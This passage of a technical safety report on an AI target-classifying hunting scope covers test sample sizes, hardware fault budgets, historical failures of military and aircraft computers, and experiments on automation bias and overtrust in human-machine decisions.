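If the scope misses one person, the maker has to keep that picture in the test, which then needs about 4,740 people to support the same bound. With two misses, it needs about 6,300.

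This method is impractical for showing very low failure rates. To show fewer than one hazard per 10 million hours, a single device would have to run for 30 million hours, or about 3,400 years, without one. Peleska and colleagues therefore estimate each channel's error rate from tests and use those estimates to calculate the rate for the whole train. They also group images by how the network processes them internally, so that the test covers every group.

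A bound on the miss rate for all people does not tightly limit the miss rate in rare situations. If 1 percent of the 2,995 people in the test are crouching in brush, that is only about 30 people. Detecting all 30 shows only that the miss rate for such people is below about 10 percent. TR 5469 suggests including more rare but serious events. To show a miss rate below 0.1 percent in each of 20 scenarios, the maker would need to test the classifier on about 60,000 people.

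### When the trials aren't independent

Successive frames of the same person aren't independent, as the previous section explained. A standard correction estimates how many independent trials they are worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of frames per person, and $\rho$ measures how similar the results are for frames of the same person, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 30 people, 100 frames of each and a $\rho$ of 0.5, the 3,000 frames provide only as much information as about 59 independent trials. The upper bound on the miss rate therefore rises from 0.1 percent to about 5 percent.

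The Fraunhofer study shows how much depends on this assumption. Kurzidem and colleagues tested their detector on 2,520 difficult frames in which they had marked people 7,532 times. It missed 1,897 of these, or 25 percent. Their limit was one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and they calculated how many frames in a row the system would have to combine:

$$0.2518^9 \approx 0.000004 < 0.00001$$

Kurzidem and colleagues state that nine frames would be enough if the misses were independent. But they found systematic causes that last for many frames, such as partly hidden people, unusual poses and protective suits. Their first countermeasures were more cameras and a motion detector that doesn't use AI.

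The calculation also compares a chance per group of frames with a limit per hour. At 30 frames per second, an hour contains 12,000 groups of nine. If a person stayed in view throughout, the system would miss them in every frame of a group about 0.05 times per hour, nearly 5,000 times the limit. Meeting the limit would require 15 frames per group, even if misses were independent. Whether a miss lasting 0.3 seconds is dangerous depends on the robot's speed and its distance from the person.

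Repeated testing is another way to lose independence. If 20 networks each miss exactly 0.1 percent of people and the maker tests each on 2,995 new people, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one network misses nobody. If the maker then sells that network and reports only its test, the evidence doesn't support the claimed bound. The same problem arises when developers retrain a network on the people it missed and test it on those people again.

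Finally, the test pictures have to resemble those the scope will take in use. A test on clear winter pictures can't bound the miss rate on summer evenings, however many pictures it includes.

### How many faults must engineers inject?

In a fault-injection campaign, engineers usually want to estimate a share, such as the share of bit flips that are dangerous. The sample size depends on the true share $p$ and the acceptable margin $e$:

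$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \cdot p(1-p)}{e^2}$$

The factor 1.96 corresponds to 95 percent confidence. Because engineers don't know $p$ in advance, they use 0.5, which gives the largest sample. For a margin of one percentage point, $n$ is 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.01², or 9,604. The size of the memory barely changes the sample size. For the example scope's 24 million weight bits, an exact calculation gives about 9,600, which is about how many faults Ruospo and colleagues injected into most layers.

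A margin of one percentage point is too wide for rare dangers. If 1 percent of flips are disastrous, an estimate of "1 percent, plus or minus 1" allows for anything from almost none to twice that share, and narrowing the margin to a tenth of a point takes about 38,000 flips. If 9,604 random flips cause no disaster, the maker can conclude only that fewer than about one flip in 3,200 is disastrous, which still allows for up to 7,500 disastrous bits in the scope's weights.

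Engineers need a separate fault-injection campaign to measure diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous faults that a check detects. To show that coverage is above 99 percent, they need the check to catch 299 dangerous faults without missing any. If 1 percent of random bit flips are dangerous, they have to inject about 30,000 flips to produce 299 dangerous faults.

These sample sizes count only faults, so even a large campaign can't make up for a small selection of test pictures.

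### A risk budget for the example scope

The budget covers 100 hours of use, during which ten people come into view. It starts from these inputs:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Bit flips | 1,000 FIT per million bits | Assumption |
| Weight memory | 24 million bits | Design of the example scope |
| Dangerous share of flips | 1% | Assumption, close to test results |
| Use | 100 hours | Assumption |
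| People in view | 10 | Assumption |
| Miss rate of the network | 1% | Assumption, probably optimistic |

At 1,000 FIT per million bits, the whole weight memory has a rate of 24,000 FIT (failures per billion hours), or 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ flips per hour. The number of dangerous flips in 100 hours is

$$2.4\times10^{-5} \times 0.01 \times 100 = 2.4\times10^{-5}$$

or one in about 42,000 scopes. The result equals the hourly rate of all flips only because 1 percent of 100 is 1. Over the same 100 hours, the network's own errors cause 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 missed people.

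| | One scope | 100,000 scopes | 100,000 scopes, 99% diagnostic coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous bit flips | 0.000024 | 2.4 | 0.024 |
| People missed by the network | 0.1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

These are average numbers of misses, not of accidents. A missed person is harmed only if the hunter also mistakes them for game and fires. If misses are independent, about 10 percent of hunters would have at least one. The share would be lower if misses cluster in certain terrain.

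Error-correcting memory and other checks with 99 percent coverage would prevent about 2.4 dangerous faults among 100,000 scopes, while lowering the miss rate from 1 to 0.9 percent would prevent 1,000 misses. A maker who advertises 99 percent diagnostic coverage has therefore reduced only the smaller part of the risk. Hardware checks are still worthwhile because they are cheap, and without them a fleet of this size would have a 91 percent chance of at least one dangerous bit flip.

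Coverage also applies only to the faults the maker tested. Suppose that 90 percent of dangerous faults occur in memory and the rest in registers and control circuits. If the checks catch 99.9 percent of the memory faults and 60 percent of the others, total coverage is 96 percent, and nearly all undetected faults are outside the memory. A detected fault counts as covered only if the scope reacts before the hunter can fire.

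The flip rate is a round number that the maker would have to replace with beam measurements of the actual memory chip. The share of flips that are dangerous is easier to support. In the Iowa study, fewer than 4 percent of flips changed the label, and about 26 to 37 percent of those changes were dangerous for a car, so at most about 1 to 1.5 percent of flips were dangerous. However, those flips were in the activations of floating-point networks, not in 8-bit weights.

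Measured miss rates are far above 1 percent. The Fraunhofer detector missed 25 percent of people, which would mean 2.5 misses per scope and 250,000 across 100,000 scopes. The standard thermal detector that Venkat and Anjali tested missed about 45 percent. Both tests were difficult and counted people in single images. A hunter watches a person over many frames, so the miss rate per encounter should be lower, but not as low as it would be if misses in different frames were independent.

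### When would hardware faults matter more?

To compare hardware faults directly with model errors, the maker has to estimate how many people a fault affects. If the scope reloads its weights at every start and each outing lasts five hours, a bit flip in the weights lasts 2.5 hours on average. If ten people come into view per 100 hours of use, an average of 0.25 people will do so during those 2.5 hours. The table below uses the pessimistic assumption that a dangerous fault makes the scope miss every person.

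| Situation | People missed through hardware faults, 100,000 scopes | Hardware causes more misses than the network if the network misses fewer than |
|---|---|---|
| Budget as above, no checks | 0.6 | 1 in 1.7 million |
| 10 times as many flips | 6 | 1 in 170,000 |
| Weights never reloaded | 12 | 1 in 83,000 |
| 300 times as many flips | 180 | 1 in 5,600 |
| Permanent dangerous fault in 1 scope in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

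More cosmic-ray neutrons reach a device at high altitude, because less air shields it. The factors are round assumptions, 10 for high mountains and 300 for an airliner's cruising altitude. Even at 300 times the flip rate, a network that misses 1 percent of people would cause more than 50 times as many misses as the hardware. Soft errors would cause most misses only if the classifier were very accurate or the radiation were much stronger, as in space.

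A low battery could have a larger effect than altitude, because the share of wrong bits rises exponentially as the voltage falls. It would also flip many bits at once, so the 1 percent share of dangerous flips, which comes from tests that flipped one bit at a time, would no longer apply.

On the ground, hardware is more likely to matter because of ageing or badly made chips. A permanent fault can affect every person the scope is pointed at. The figure of one scope in 1,000 is taken from the rate of silent errors that Meta reports for its data centres. A scope's simpler chip may well fail less often, and most of its faults probably wouldn't hide people. If only one such fault in 100 did, the 1,000 misses would fall to 10.

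The scope could classify a set of the stored test pictures described earlier each time it starts. If this caught 90 percent of the permanent dangerous faults, the 1,000 misses in the last row would fall to about 100.

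## What happened when faulty outputs reached weapons, warning systems and aircraft?

Wrong outputs from military and aircraft computers have sent bomber crews running to their aircraft, led to the deaths of soldiers and airmen, and injured airline passengers. Of the cases below, the four with the fullest official records involved no AI: the false missile warnings of June 1980, two Patriot accidents in 1991 and 2003, and the sudden descent of a JetBlue airliner in 2025. They show what happens when a person or a machine acts on a wrong output, which depends little on what produced it, but they can't show how often a neural network errs. In a smaller case that did involve AI, a school camera system mistook a bag of crisps for a gun.

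### The missile warnings of June 1980

NORAD, a joint US and Canadian command, watches for missile attacks on North America. In 1980 it passed its warnings to three other command posts, including one in the Pentagon and one at the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers. To test the lines, NORAD's computers continuously sent messages. These had the same format as a real warning, but with zeros for the number of attacking missiles, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980).

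A faulty chip in the machine that assembled these messages replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random. In binary, 0 is 0000 and 2 is 0010, so one wrong bit can turn a 0 into a 2. The US government's auditors also blamed the software, which did not check outgoing warnings well enough (GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981)).

At about 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command (SAC) falsely showed two missiles launched from submarines. The number soon jumped to 200. In less than two minutes, SAC ordered its bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from the defence secretary to President Carter. Six minutes after the first false display, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles. Six minutes later, the Pentagon's screen showed 200, and then 220 that had supposedly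 already hit. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. SAC ended its alert 33 minutes after the first display.

Hart and Goldwater give three reasons why the officers on duty doubted the warning within minutes. No satellite or radar had detected a missile, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and the command posts were seeing different numbers. The first reason was the strongest, because data from the satellites and from one type of radar reached SAC directly, bypassing the faulty machine.

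NORAD's own screen received its data by another route and never showed the false missiles, so NORAD could tell SAC that it saw no attack. But NORAD could not see what it was sending to everyone else.

The bomber crews still started their engines. SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert them at any sign of an attack, because bombers on the ground would have only minutes to escape. The senators defend this as prudent, since starting the engines did not send the bombers on a mission.

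NORAD first added a program to block the error, then ran the computers in the same configuration as on 3 June to find its source. The error came back on 6 June despite the program. SAC's display showed 2,000 missiles, and the crews started their engines again. This time NORAD immediately reported that it had no confidence in the displays.

NORAD then switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software. It also changed the test message so it no longer resembled a warning, added parity and cyclic redundancy checks, and installed a screen that showed outgoing messages. According to a NORAD talking paper, Budura (1980), *3/6 June False Indications*, SAC also changed its rule and would now wait until NORAD expressed confidence in a warning or direct sensor data arrived.

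Sources disagree about how dangerous the false warnings were. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not come close to starting a nuclear war. GAO wrote that the recent false warnings, including one in 1979 caused by test data in the live system, had nearly caused an international crisis. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the outcome could have been worse if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time or if relations had been more tense.

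The explanation of a single bad chip also has gaps. In a July 1980 memo cited by the National Security Archive, the defence secretary told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again in tests. Some of the displayed numbers, such as 9,000 on 28 May and 6 on 6 June, contain digits other than 0 and 2. An engineering analysis for NORAD nevertheless named the chip as the cause. The warning system continued to produce false reports after the repairs, according to GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, testimony given about four years after the false warnings.

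### The Patriot clock at Dhahran

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles at them. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile. The Scud hit an army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. It also wounded 97 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*.

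The fault was in the design, and no part had broken. The computer counted time in tenths of a second as a whole number, then converted the count to seconds. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) explains that the computer could not do this accurately because its registers held only 24 bits. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. The errors that GAO lists match a calculation in which the computer cut off one tenth after 23 binary places:

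$$0.1-\frac{838{,}860}{2^{23}}\approx 0.0000000954$$

The computer therefore lost about a ten-millionth of a second at every count. In 100 hours it counted 3.6 million tenths, and the error grew to

$$3{,}600{,}000 \times 0.0000000954 \approx 0.343 \text{ seconds}$$

After detecting a possible Scud, the Patriot predicted where it would be next and processed radar signals only from that area, called the range gate. An error in the time used for this prediction put the range gate in the wrong place.

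| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The distances imply a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres per second. GAO's text gives Mach 5, or 3,750 miles per hour, which would make the last shift about 575 metres. By either figure, the Scud was far outside the range gate. The Patriot could no longer track a Scud after running for about 20 hours, when the shift reached half the range gate, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

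The system searched the wrong area and found nothing there, so it did not engage the Scud. No alarm alerted the crew to the error.

Two weeks earlier, on 11 February, the Patriot project office had received Israeli data that showed a 20 percent shift after eight hours. The shift grew in proportion to time, so Army officials could have calculated that it would reach 50 percent after 20 hours, but GAO found that they did not use the data this way. They assumed that other users did not run their systems for so long.

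The Army released corrected software on 16 February. Five days later, it warned Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but did not say how long that was. Restarting the system every few hours would have solved the problem, because each restart set the clock back to zero. A restart took only 60 to 90 seconds. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, a day after the attack. The project office later tested whether long run times caused other problems.

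The Israelis had found the shift because they attached data recorders to their Patriots. American commanders had recorders too but chose not to use them, fearing that the recorders might shut the system down.

Most checks for hardware errors would not have helped, because a second computer running the same software would have made the same error. A scope maker could make a similar mistake by testing for only an hour at a time and missing a software error that builds up slowly over a day's hunting.

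### A Tornado labelled as a missile

Twelve years later, the Patriot system failed in the opposite way, by reporting a threat that did not exist. On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The main public account is the summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004).

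The Patriot's computer classified objects by programmed criteria, such as their flight profile. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, were very broad because they covered many types of these missiles from around the world. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

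A hardware fault removed the main protection against such an error. Military aircraft carry an identification system, IFF ("identification friend or foe"), that answers radio queries with a code. The Tornado's system did not answer, most likely because of a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit, so the crew did not know about it. The system had passed a check on the ground, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission.

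The Patriot's screen wrongly displayed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

Several other sources of information could have revealed the mistake:

- The battery could query the aircraft's encrypted IFF code, but it had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. If the power failure had silenced the Tornado's whole IFF system, these codes would have made no difference. The inquiry still judged that their absence made the accident more likely.
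- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so they lacked the wider picture of who was flying where.
- Time would probably have helped as well. The inquiry found that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because its flight path was changing. But their training had taught them to fire early and trust the system, and had not focused on recognising false alarms.

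Caplin (2004), the minister who presented the findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft test its IFF with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning respond to every type of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence reported in 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations.

In both the Patriot and version B of the example scope, a part that stops working makes a shot more likely. The Patriot treated a missing reply as evidence of a missile, and version B's trigger still works when the display is blank.

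### The JetBlue descent and the recall of the A320

A suspected bit flip led to one of the largest aircraft recalls on record. On 30 October 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230, an Airbus A320, was cruising at 35,000 feet from Cancún to Newark when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots and it lost about 100 feet in smooth air. Four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. These details come from the US accident investigators, the NTSB, whose text is republished by the independent website NTSB Reports in *October 30, 2025 · Airbus A320-232 · N605JB* (2025).

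The autopilot stayed on and corrected the descent after four to five seconds. Early information in the French investigator BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025* suggests that the drop happened as control switched between two of the aircraft's elevator aileron computers (ELACs). ELACs are conventional computers that move control surfaces on the tail and wings. JetBlue identified the second ELAC as faulty and replaced it, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*.

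Airbus went further than the investigators and told airlines that one type of ELAC had a weakness when it ran software version L104 and was exposed to solar flares. In the worst case, the elevators on the tail could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. Publicly, Airbus said that "intense solar radiation" could corrupt data needed for the flight controls (Kammel and Philip, 2025, *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident*).

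According to *Single Event Upset*, by the Belgian space-weather centre SIDC, Airbus tested several possible causes on a simulator connected to real aircraft parts and ruled out all except a bit flip from radiation. No public report describes a corrupted bit from the flight, though such an error might leave no trace.

The Sun is also an unlikely cause. No burst of solar particles was under way on 30 October, so SIDC considers a cosmic ray more plausible. A strong solar storm hit two weeks later. At its peak, radiation at flight altitude could have caused about 60 errors per hour in each gigabyte of memory. At that rate, the example scope's 3 megabytes of weights would have one bit flip every five or six hours, compared with one in nearly five years under the risk budget's assumptions for ground use.

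The NTSB has not confirmed a bit flip. It mentions the ELAC's software design only as "a possible contributing factor" and attributes that assessment to Airbus. It published a preliminary report in January 2026, and its investigation was still open when Daniels wrote that May. The pages on record include no final report. Daniels guesses that L104 added a function that the other computer channels did not cross-check.

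In 2008, a Qantas A330 dived suddenly over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 passengers. Investigators found that a faulty sensor unit had sent false spikes in its readings of the angle between the wings and the airflow, and that the flight computers could misread two spikes about 1.2 seconds apart as a sign that the aircraft was about to stall. They considered a bit flip extremely unlikely. Airbus redesigned how the computers process the angle data.

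On 28 November 2025, without waiting for a final explanation of the A320 fault, European regulators ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected ELACs before the next flight. They allowed up to three flights without passengers to reach a workshop. About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected. Most needed only a return to the previous software, but about 1,000 older ones needed new hardware, according to people who spoke to Kammel and Philip. Within days, fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the change (Flying's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*).

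### A school camera and a strike on a school

On 20 October 2025, an AI gun-detection system at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, raised an alarm about a 16-year-old student. The system, made by the American company Omnilert, searches footage from ordinary security cameras for weapons. The student told the television station WBAL that he had been holding an empty bag of crisps. Armed police handcuffed and searched him and found no weapon.

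Nobody has reported a hardware fault, so this was probably a model error. According to the principal's letter to families, the school district's security staff reviewed the alert and cancelled it after confirming that there was no gun. The principal, who had not realised that the alert had been cancelled, reported the matter to the school's police officer, who called for support.

Omnilert and the school superintendent both said the system had worked as intended, because it had flagged a picture for people to review. That is true of the software, but the review was meant to keep a false alarm from reaching the police. A county councilman called for a review of the procedures.

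A strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children in 2026, during the US-Israeli war on Iran. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. None of these is a known component fault, which makes this a different kind of case. Palantir, which makes the targeting software Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was to blame. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November 2026, so the part AI played remains unclear. If the information about the building was out of date, a computer could have processed it correctly and still presented the school as a target.

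### Which independent check stopped the harm?

In each of the five cases where the sequence of events is reasonably clear, some source of information could have exposed the error or limited its effects, but it prevented serious harm in only two.

| Case | Independent check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missile warnings, 1980 | Satellites and radars | Engines started, but no bomber took off |
| Dhahran, 1991 | Israeli recordings of the shift | Correction arrived a day late, 28 killed |
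| Tornado, 2003 | IFF and the wider air picture | Neither worked or reached the crew, two killed |
| JetBlue, 2025 | Autopilot | Descent ended within seconds, 22 minor injuries |
| School camera, 2025 | Review by security staff | Alert cancelled, but police still came |

The satellites and radars were a useful check in 1980 because some of their data bypassed the faulty machine. An independent check can still fail, however. The Tornado's IFF was separate from the Patriot's classification rules, but a single fault disabled it without warning, and the Patriot treated the lack of a reply as a reason to fire.

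At Dhahran and at the school, someone had already found the error, but the information either did not reach the people who were about to act or reached them in a form they couldn't use. The warning to Patriot crews referred to "very long run times", which was much less informative than "restart every eight hours" would have been.

The autopilot case is the least certain. Investigators say the autopilot corrected the descent, but they haven't published a full account of which computer was in control at each moment. The switch between ELACs may have ended the faulty command, caused the drop, or done both.

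The time available also differed. A missile from the Soviet Union would have taken about 30 minutes to arrive, and SAC could shut down its engines again. The Patriot crew had one minute and could not undo the launch. A hunter may fire within a second or two of seeing a label, so a check as long as a phone call to another command post would come too late.

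## Does the person in control catch the error?

A person can catch a wrong label if they notice something the classifier missed and trust their own eyes enough to act on it, but they often don't. In two experiments involving a simulated missile strike, people abandoned their own answer more than half the time when a robot contradicted it, even though the robot's advice was random.

### How often hunters shoot people they take for game

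Hunters rarely shoot a person they have mistaken for an animal. Pennsylvania recorded 13 hunting-related shootings in 2025 among 831,203 licensed hunters, according to the Pennsylvania Game Commission's *Pennsylvania 2025 Hunting-Related Shooting Incident Annual Report* (2026). In three of them, or one per 277,000 hunters, the shooter mistook a person for game. All three happened on turkey hunts. Nobody died, and none of the three victims wore fluorescent orange.

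Other states also report low numbers. The Texas Parks and Wildlife Department's *2025 hunting accident report* lists two such cases in five years. New York had only seven hunting-related shootings of any kind in 2025, five of them self-inflicted (Rivers, 2026, *DEC reports 2025 as New York State's safest hunting season*).

Wisconsin had 11 hunting incidents in 2026 up to 11 November, and in two of them hunters mistook people for turkeys (Wisconsin Department of Natural Resources' *Hunting incident reports*). One happened on 12 April, during a youth turkey hunt. An off-duty sheriff's deputy mistook something for a turkey's head and let his three-year-old daughter fire the shotgun, according to court documents cited in *Should Military Service Exempt You From Passing a Hunter's Safety Course?* (Krebs, 2026). The pellets hit one of the deputy's colleagues and the colleague's seven-year-old son.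 Prosecutors put the distance at 39 yards, or 36 metres (FOX6 News' *Racine County deputy accused in accidental shooting of coworker, child*), and have charged the deputy with four felonies. His military service had exempted him from the state's hunter safety course.

Hunters who mistake a person for game often expect to see an animal. One of the Pennsylvania shooters had been watching two turkeys circle him when he saw movement and thought he saw a turkey's red head. Another heard turkey calls, answered them, and fired at a man who had also been calling.

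Expectation had a similar but weaker effect in an experiment that Bryant (2009) describes in *Combat Identification (15au)*. The 28 Canadian reservists, who patrolled a simulated village, mistook friendly or neutral soldiers for enemies somewhat more often when their instructions warned of a general threat.

A scope that labels the target would have made little difference in most of the other ten Pennsylvania shootings. In the only fatal one, a hunter fired at a real deer, which a scope could correctly have labeled "game animal," and hit a man.

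The statistics also don't show how often hunters mistake a person for game, because they count only injuries and leave out cases where the hunter notices the mistake before firing.

### Trusting a device too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms of it: errors of omission, in which the user does nothing because the system raised no alert, and errors of commission, in which the user acts on the system's wrong advice.

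Suppose the shape in the brush is a person. A hunter using Version A of the example scope who sees a blank display and doesn't look again makes an error of omission. A doubtful hunter who fires because the display shows "game animal" makes an error of commission. In Version B, a trigger that moves freely could be just as persuasive, because the hunter may take it as confirmation that nobody is there.

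People can also trust a system too little, which researchers call disuse or algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification.

High accuracy can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more errors from this bias with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Under the earlier risk budget, a hunter would meet one missed person in about 1,000 hours and probably wouldn't notice, so most hunters would never have a reason to doubt the label.

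### Experiments with aids that identify soldiers

Armies have developed rifle-mounted devices meant to prevent soldiers from shooting their own side. Each device sends a laser signal, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet answers it. If no answer comes, the target may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed.

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested how people use such a device in simulations, which Bryant summarises. They used signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell friend from enemy from how ready they are to shoot. Let $H$ be the share of enemies that a participant shoots and $F$ the share of friends. A standard measure of sensitivity is

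$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on the bell curve. A participant who shoots 84 percent of enemies and 16 percent of friends has a sensitivity of about 2. One who shoots 98 percent of enemies and 50 percent of friends has nearly the same sensitivity, but is much readier to shoot. For a device of known reliability, the researchers could calculate how ready to shoot a participant ought to be. The gap between this and the participant's behaviour showed whether they relied on the device too much or too little.

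Participants were bad at estimating the device's reliability. When told the true figure, they relied on the device more appropriately. Changes in how the device worked and displayed its answer affected how much people trusted it, but generally not how much they relied on it. A maker who only asks hunters whether they trust a scope could therefore be misled about how much they rely on it.

*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* tested such an aid with live ammunition. Twelve military police soldiers wore goggles that dimmed their view to different degrees and fired rifles with an aid that was either 100 or 60 percent reliable. The aid's reliability affected how many friendly targets they shot at, by an amount that depended on how well they could see. Neither the aid nor the goggles significantly changed how many enemy targets they missed. The sample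 is small, but this is the closest of these experiments to firing a real weapon.

An aid can improve performance and still pass on its errors. In *Can soldiers trust guns that tell them where to shoot*, Hollands told Motherboard that people detected targets much better with an automatic aid than without one. But when they knew that the aid was biased towards one answer, their own answers were biased the same way. A scope biased towards "game animal" might likewise help a hunter find more deer but also make the hunter more likely to mistake a crouching person for a deer.

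### Random advice about a missile strike

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested how people respond to worthless advice. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight greyscale images for 0.65 seconds each, four marked as enemies and four as civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to say whether it had been an enemy or a civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

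| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answer changed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answer correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Answer kept when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |

In the laboratory, about 72 percent of the robot's objections were mistaken because the participant's first answer had been right. Participants would have done better to ignore the robot. They didn't know that its advice was random, but it had told them that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs.

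The robot's human appearance made little difference. One version of the robot in the online experiment was a plain machine that gave its verdict in a text box, much as a scope displays a label, and people still changed their answer 65.1 percent of the time. When the robot agreed, people who kept their answer became about 16 percentage points more confident, although its agreement was also uninformative.

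People still used some judgment. They changed correct answers less often than wrong ones, and they were more reluctant to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse. Those who kept their answer had been more confident in it from the start.

Holbrook and colleagues point out that the task did not resemble real military target identification and that the participants weren't experts. The participants had only a brief memory to rely on and never learned whether they had been right. A hunter who clearly sees a person in an open field is much better able to catch an error, but one who can't tell whether the shape in the brush is a deer may be about as unsure as these participants were.

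### Do trained people do better?

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public. The public sample came from a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries used in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). Participants identified a target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets showed less automation bias than the public, and their trust better matched the quality of the advice.

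Military education and lessons about AI may explain this, but Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove it. Fewer than half of the invited cadets volunteered, and the survey typically took them 12 minutes. The experiment doesn't show how cadets would behave when cold, tired and about to lose a target.

Experts can also give an automatic ranking too much weight. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) describes a test in which researchers shuffled the results of a fingerprint search before giving them to professional examiners. The meaningless order still influenced which prints the examiners spent the most time on.

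People who use a faulty system can learn to make its errors themselves. In the third experiment in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its typical mistakes once they no longer had its help. A hunter who has used a faulty scope for years may likewise have learned to misidentify targets the way it does.

In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of advice on military ethics, participants often questioned a robot's moral authority, and none reported following it blindly. This is weaker evidence that people resist bad advice, because it relies on what participants wrote about their own reasons. The study also concerns moral choices, and someone who doubts a computer's moral judgement may still trust it to recognise a deer.

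### Changing what the hunter sees, and when

A maker could tell hunters how reliable the scope is, since disclosing reliability helped in the experiments by Wang and colleagues. But a single overall figure wouldn't show whether the scope misses people more often in brush, where hunters need it most.

The display could instead show how reliable each answer is. In a further experiment described by Bryant, a symbol that faded as reliability fell helped participants tell friend from enemy. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when one symbol, rather than two, showed the identity and its reliability. The example scope could fade the words "game animal" as the score drops. This would help only if the scores were well calibrated, because a person mislabelled with a high score would still get an unfaded "game animal" label.

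A third option is to delay the label until the hunter has decided, or to show it only on request. Holbrook and colleagues suggest both for life-or-death decisions because similar measures reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals, but they didn't test either one. Most of their own participants changed their answer after hearing the robot, even though they had already committed to one, so a delay alone may not be enough. The study had no comparison group that heard the advice first, so we can't tell whether committing to an answer helped at all.

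### What the hunter and the scope miss together

Suppose that a hunter working alone fails to recognise 5 percent of the people in view and the scope fails to recognise 1 percent. If a warning from either is enough to prevent the shot, a person is in danger only when both fail:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{scope misses}) \times P(\text{hunter misses, given that the scope misses})$$

If the scope misses 1 percent of people, the hunter misses 5 percent, and their errors are independent, both miss the same person 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.05 percent, of the time. Out of 10,000 people, both miss 5, only the scope misses 95, and only the hunter misses 495. When the two disagree, the outcome depends on what the hunter does.

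| Situation | People missed out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Independent errors, hunter heeds every warning | 5 |
| Independent errors, hunter ignores 10% of correct "person" labels | 55 |
| Independent errors, hunter gives in to 60% of wrong labels | 62 |
| Hunter accepts every label | 100 |
| Both fail on the same images | 100 |
| Hunter ignores the scope completely | 500 |

The 60 percent figure lies between the two results from Holbrook and colleagues. It applies to the 95 people whom only the hunter recognises, so 57 of them lose their protection. The figure is probably too high for people in plain view.

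Ignoring one correct "person" label in ten does almost as much harm, because it affects the much larger group of people whom only the scope recognises. Version B prevents this error by blocking the trigger, provided the hunter can't override the interlock. But the interlock doesn't protect the 95 people whom the scope misses.

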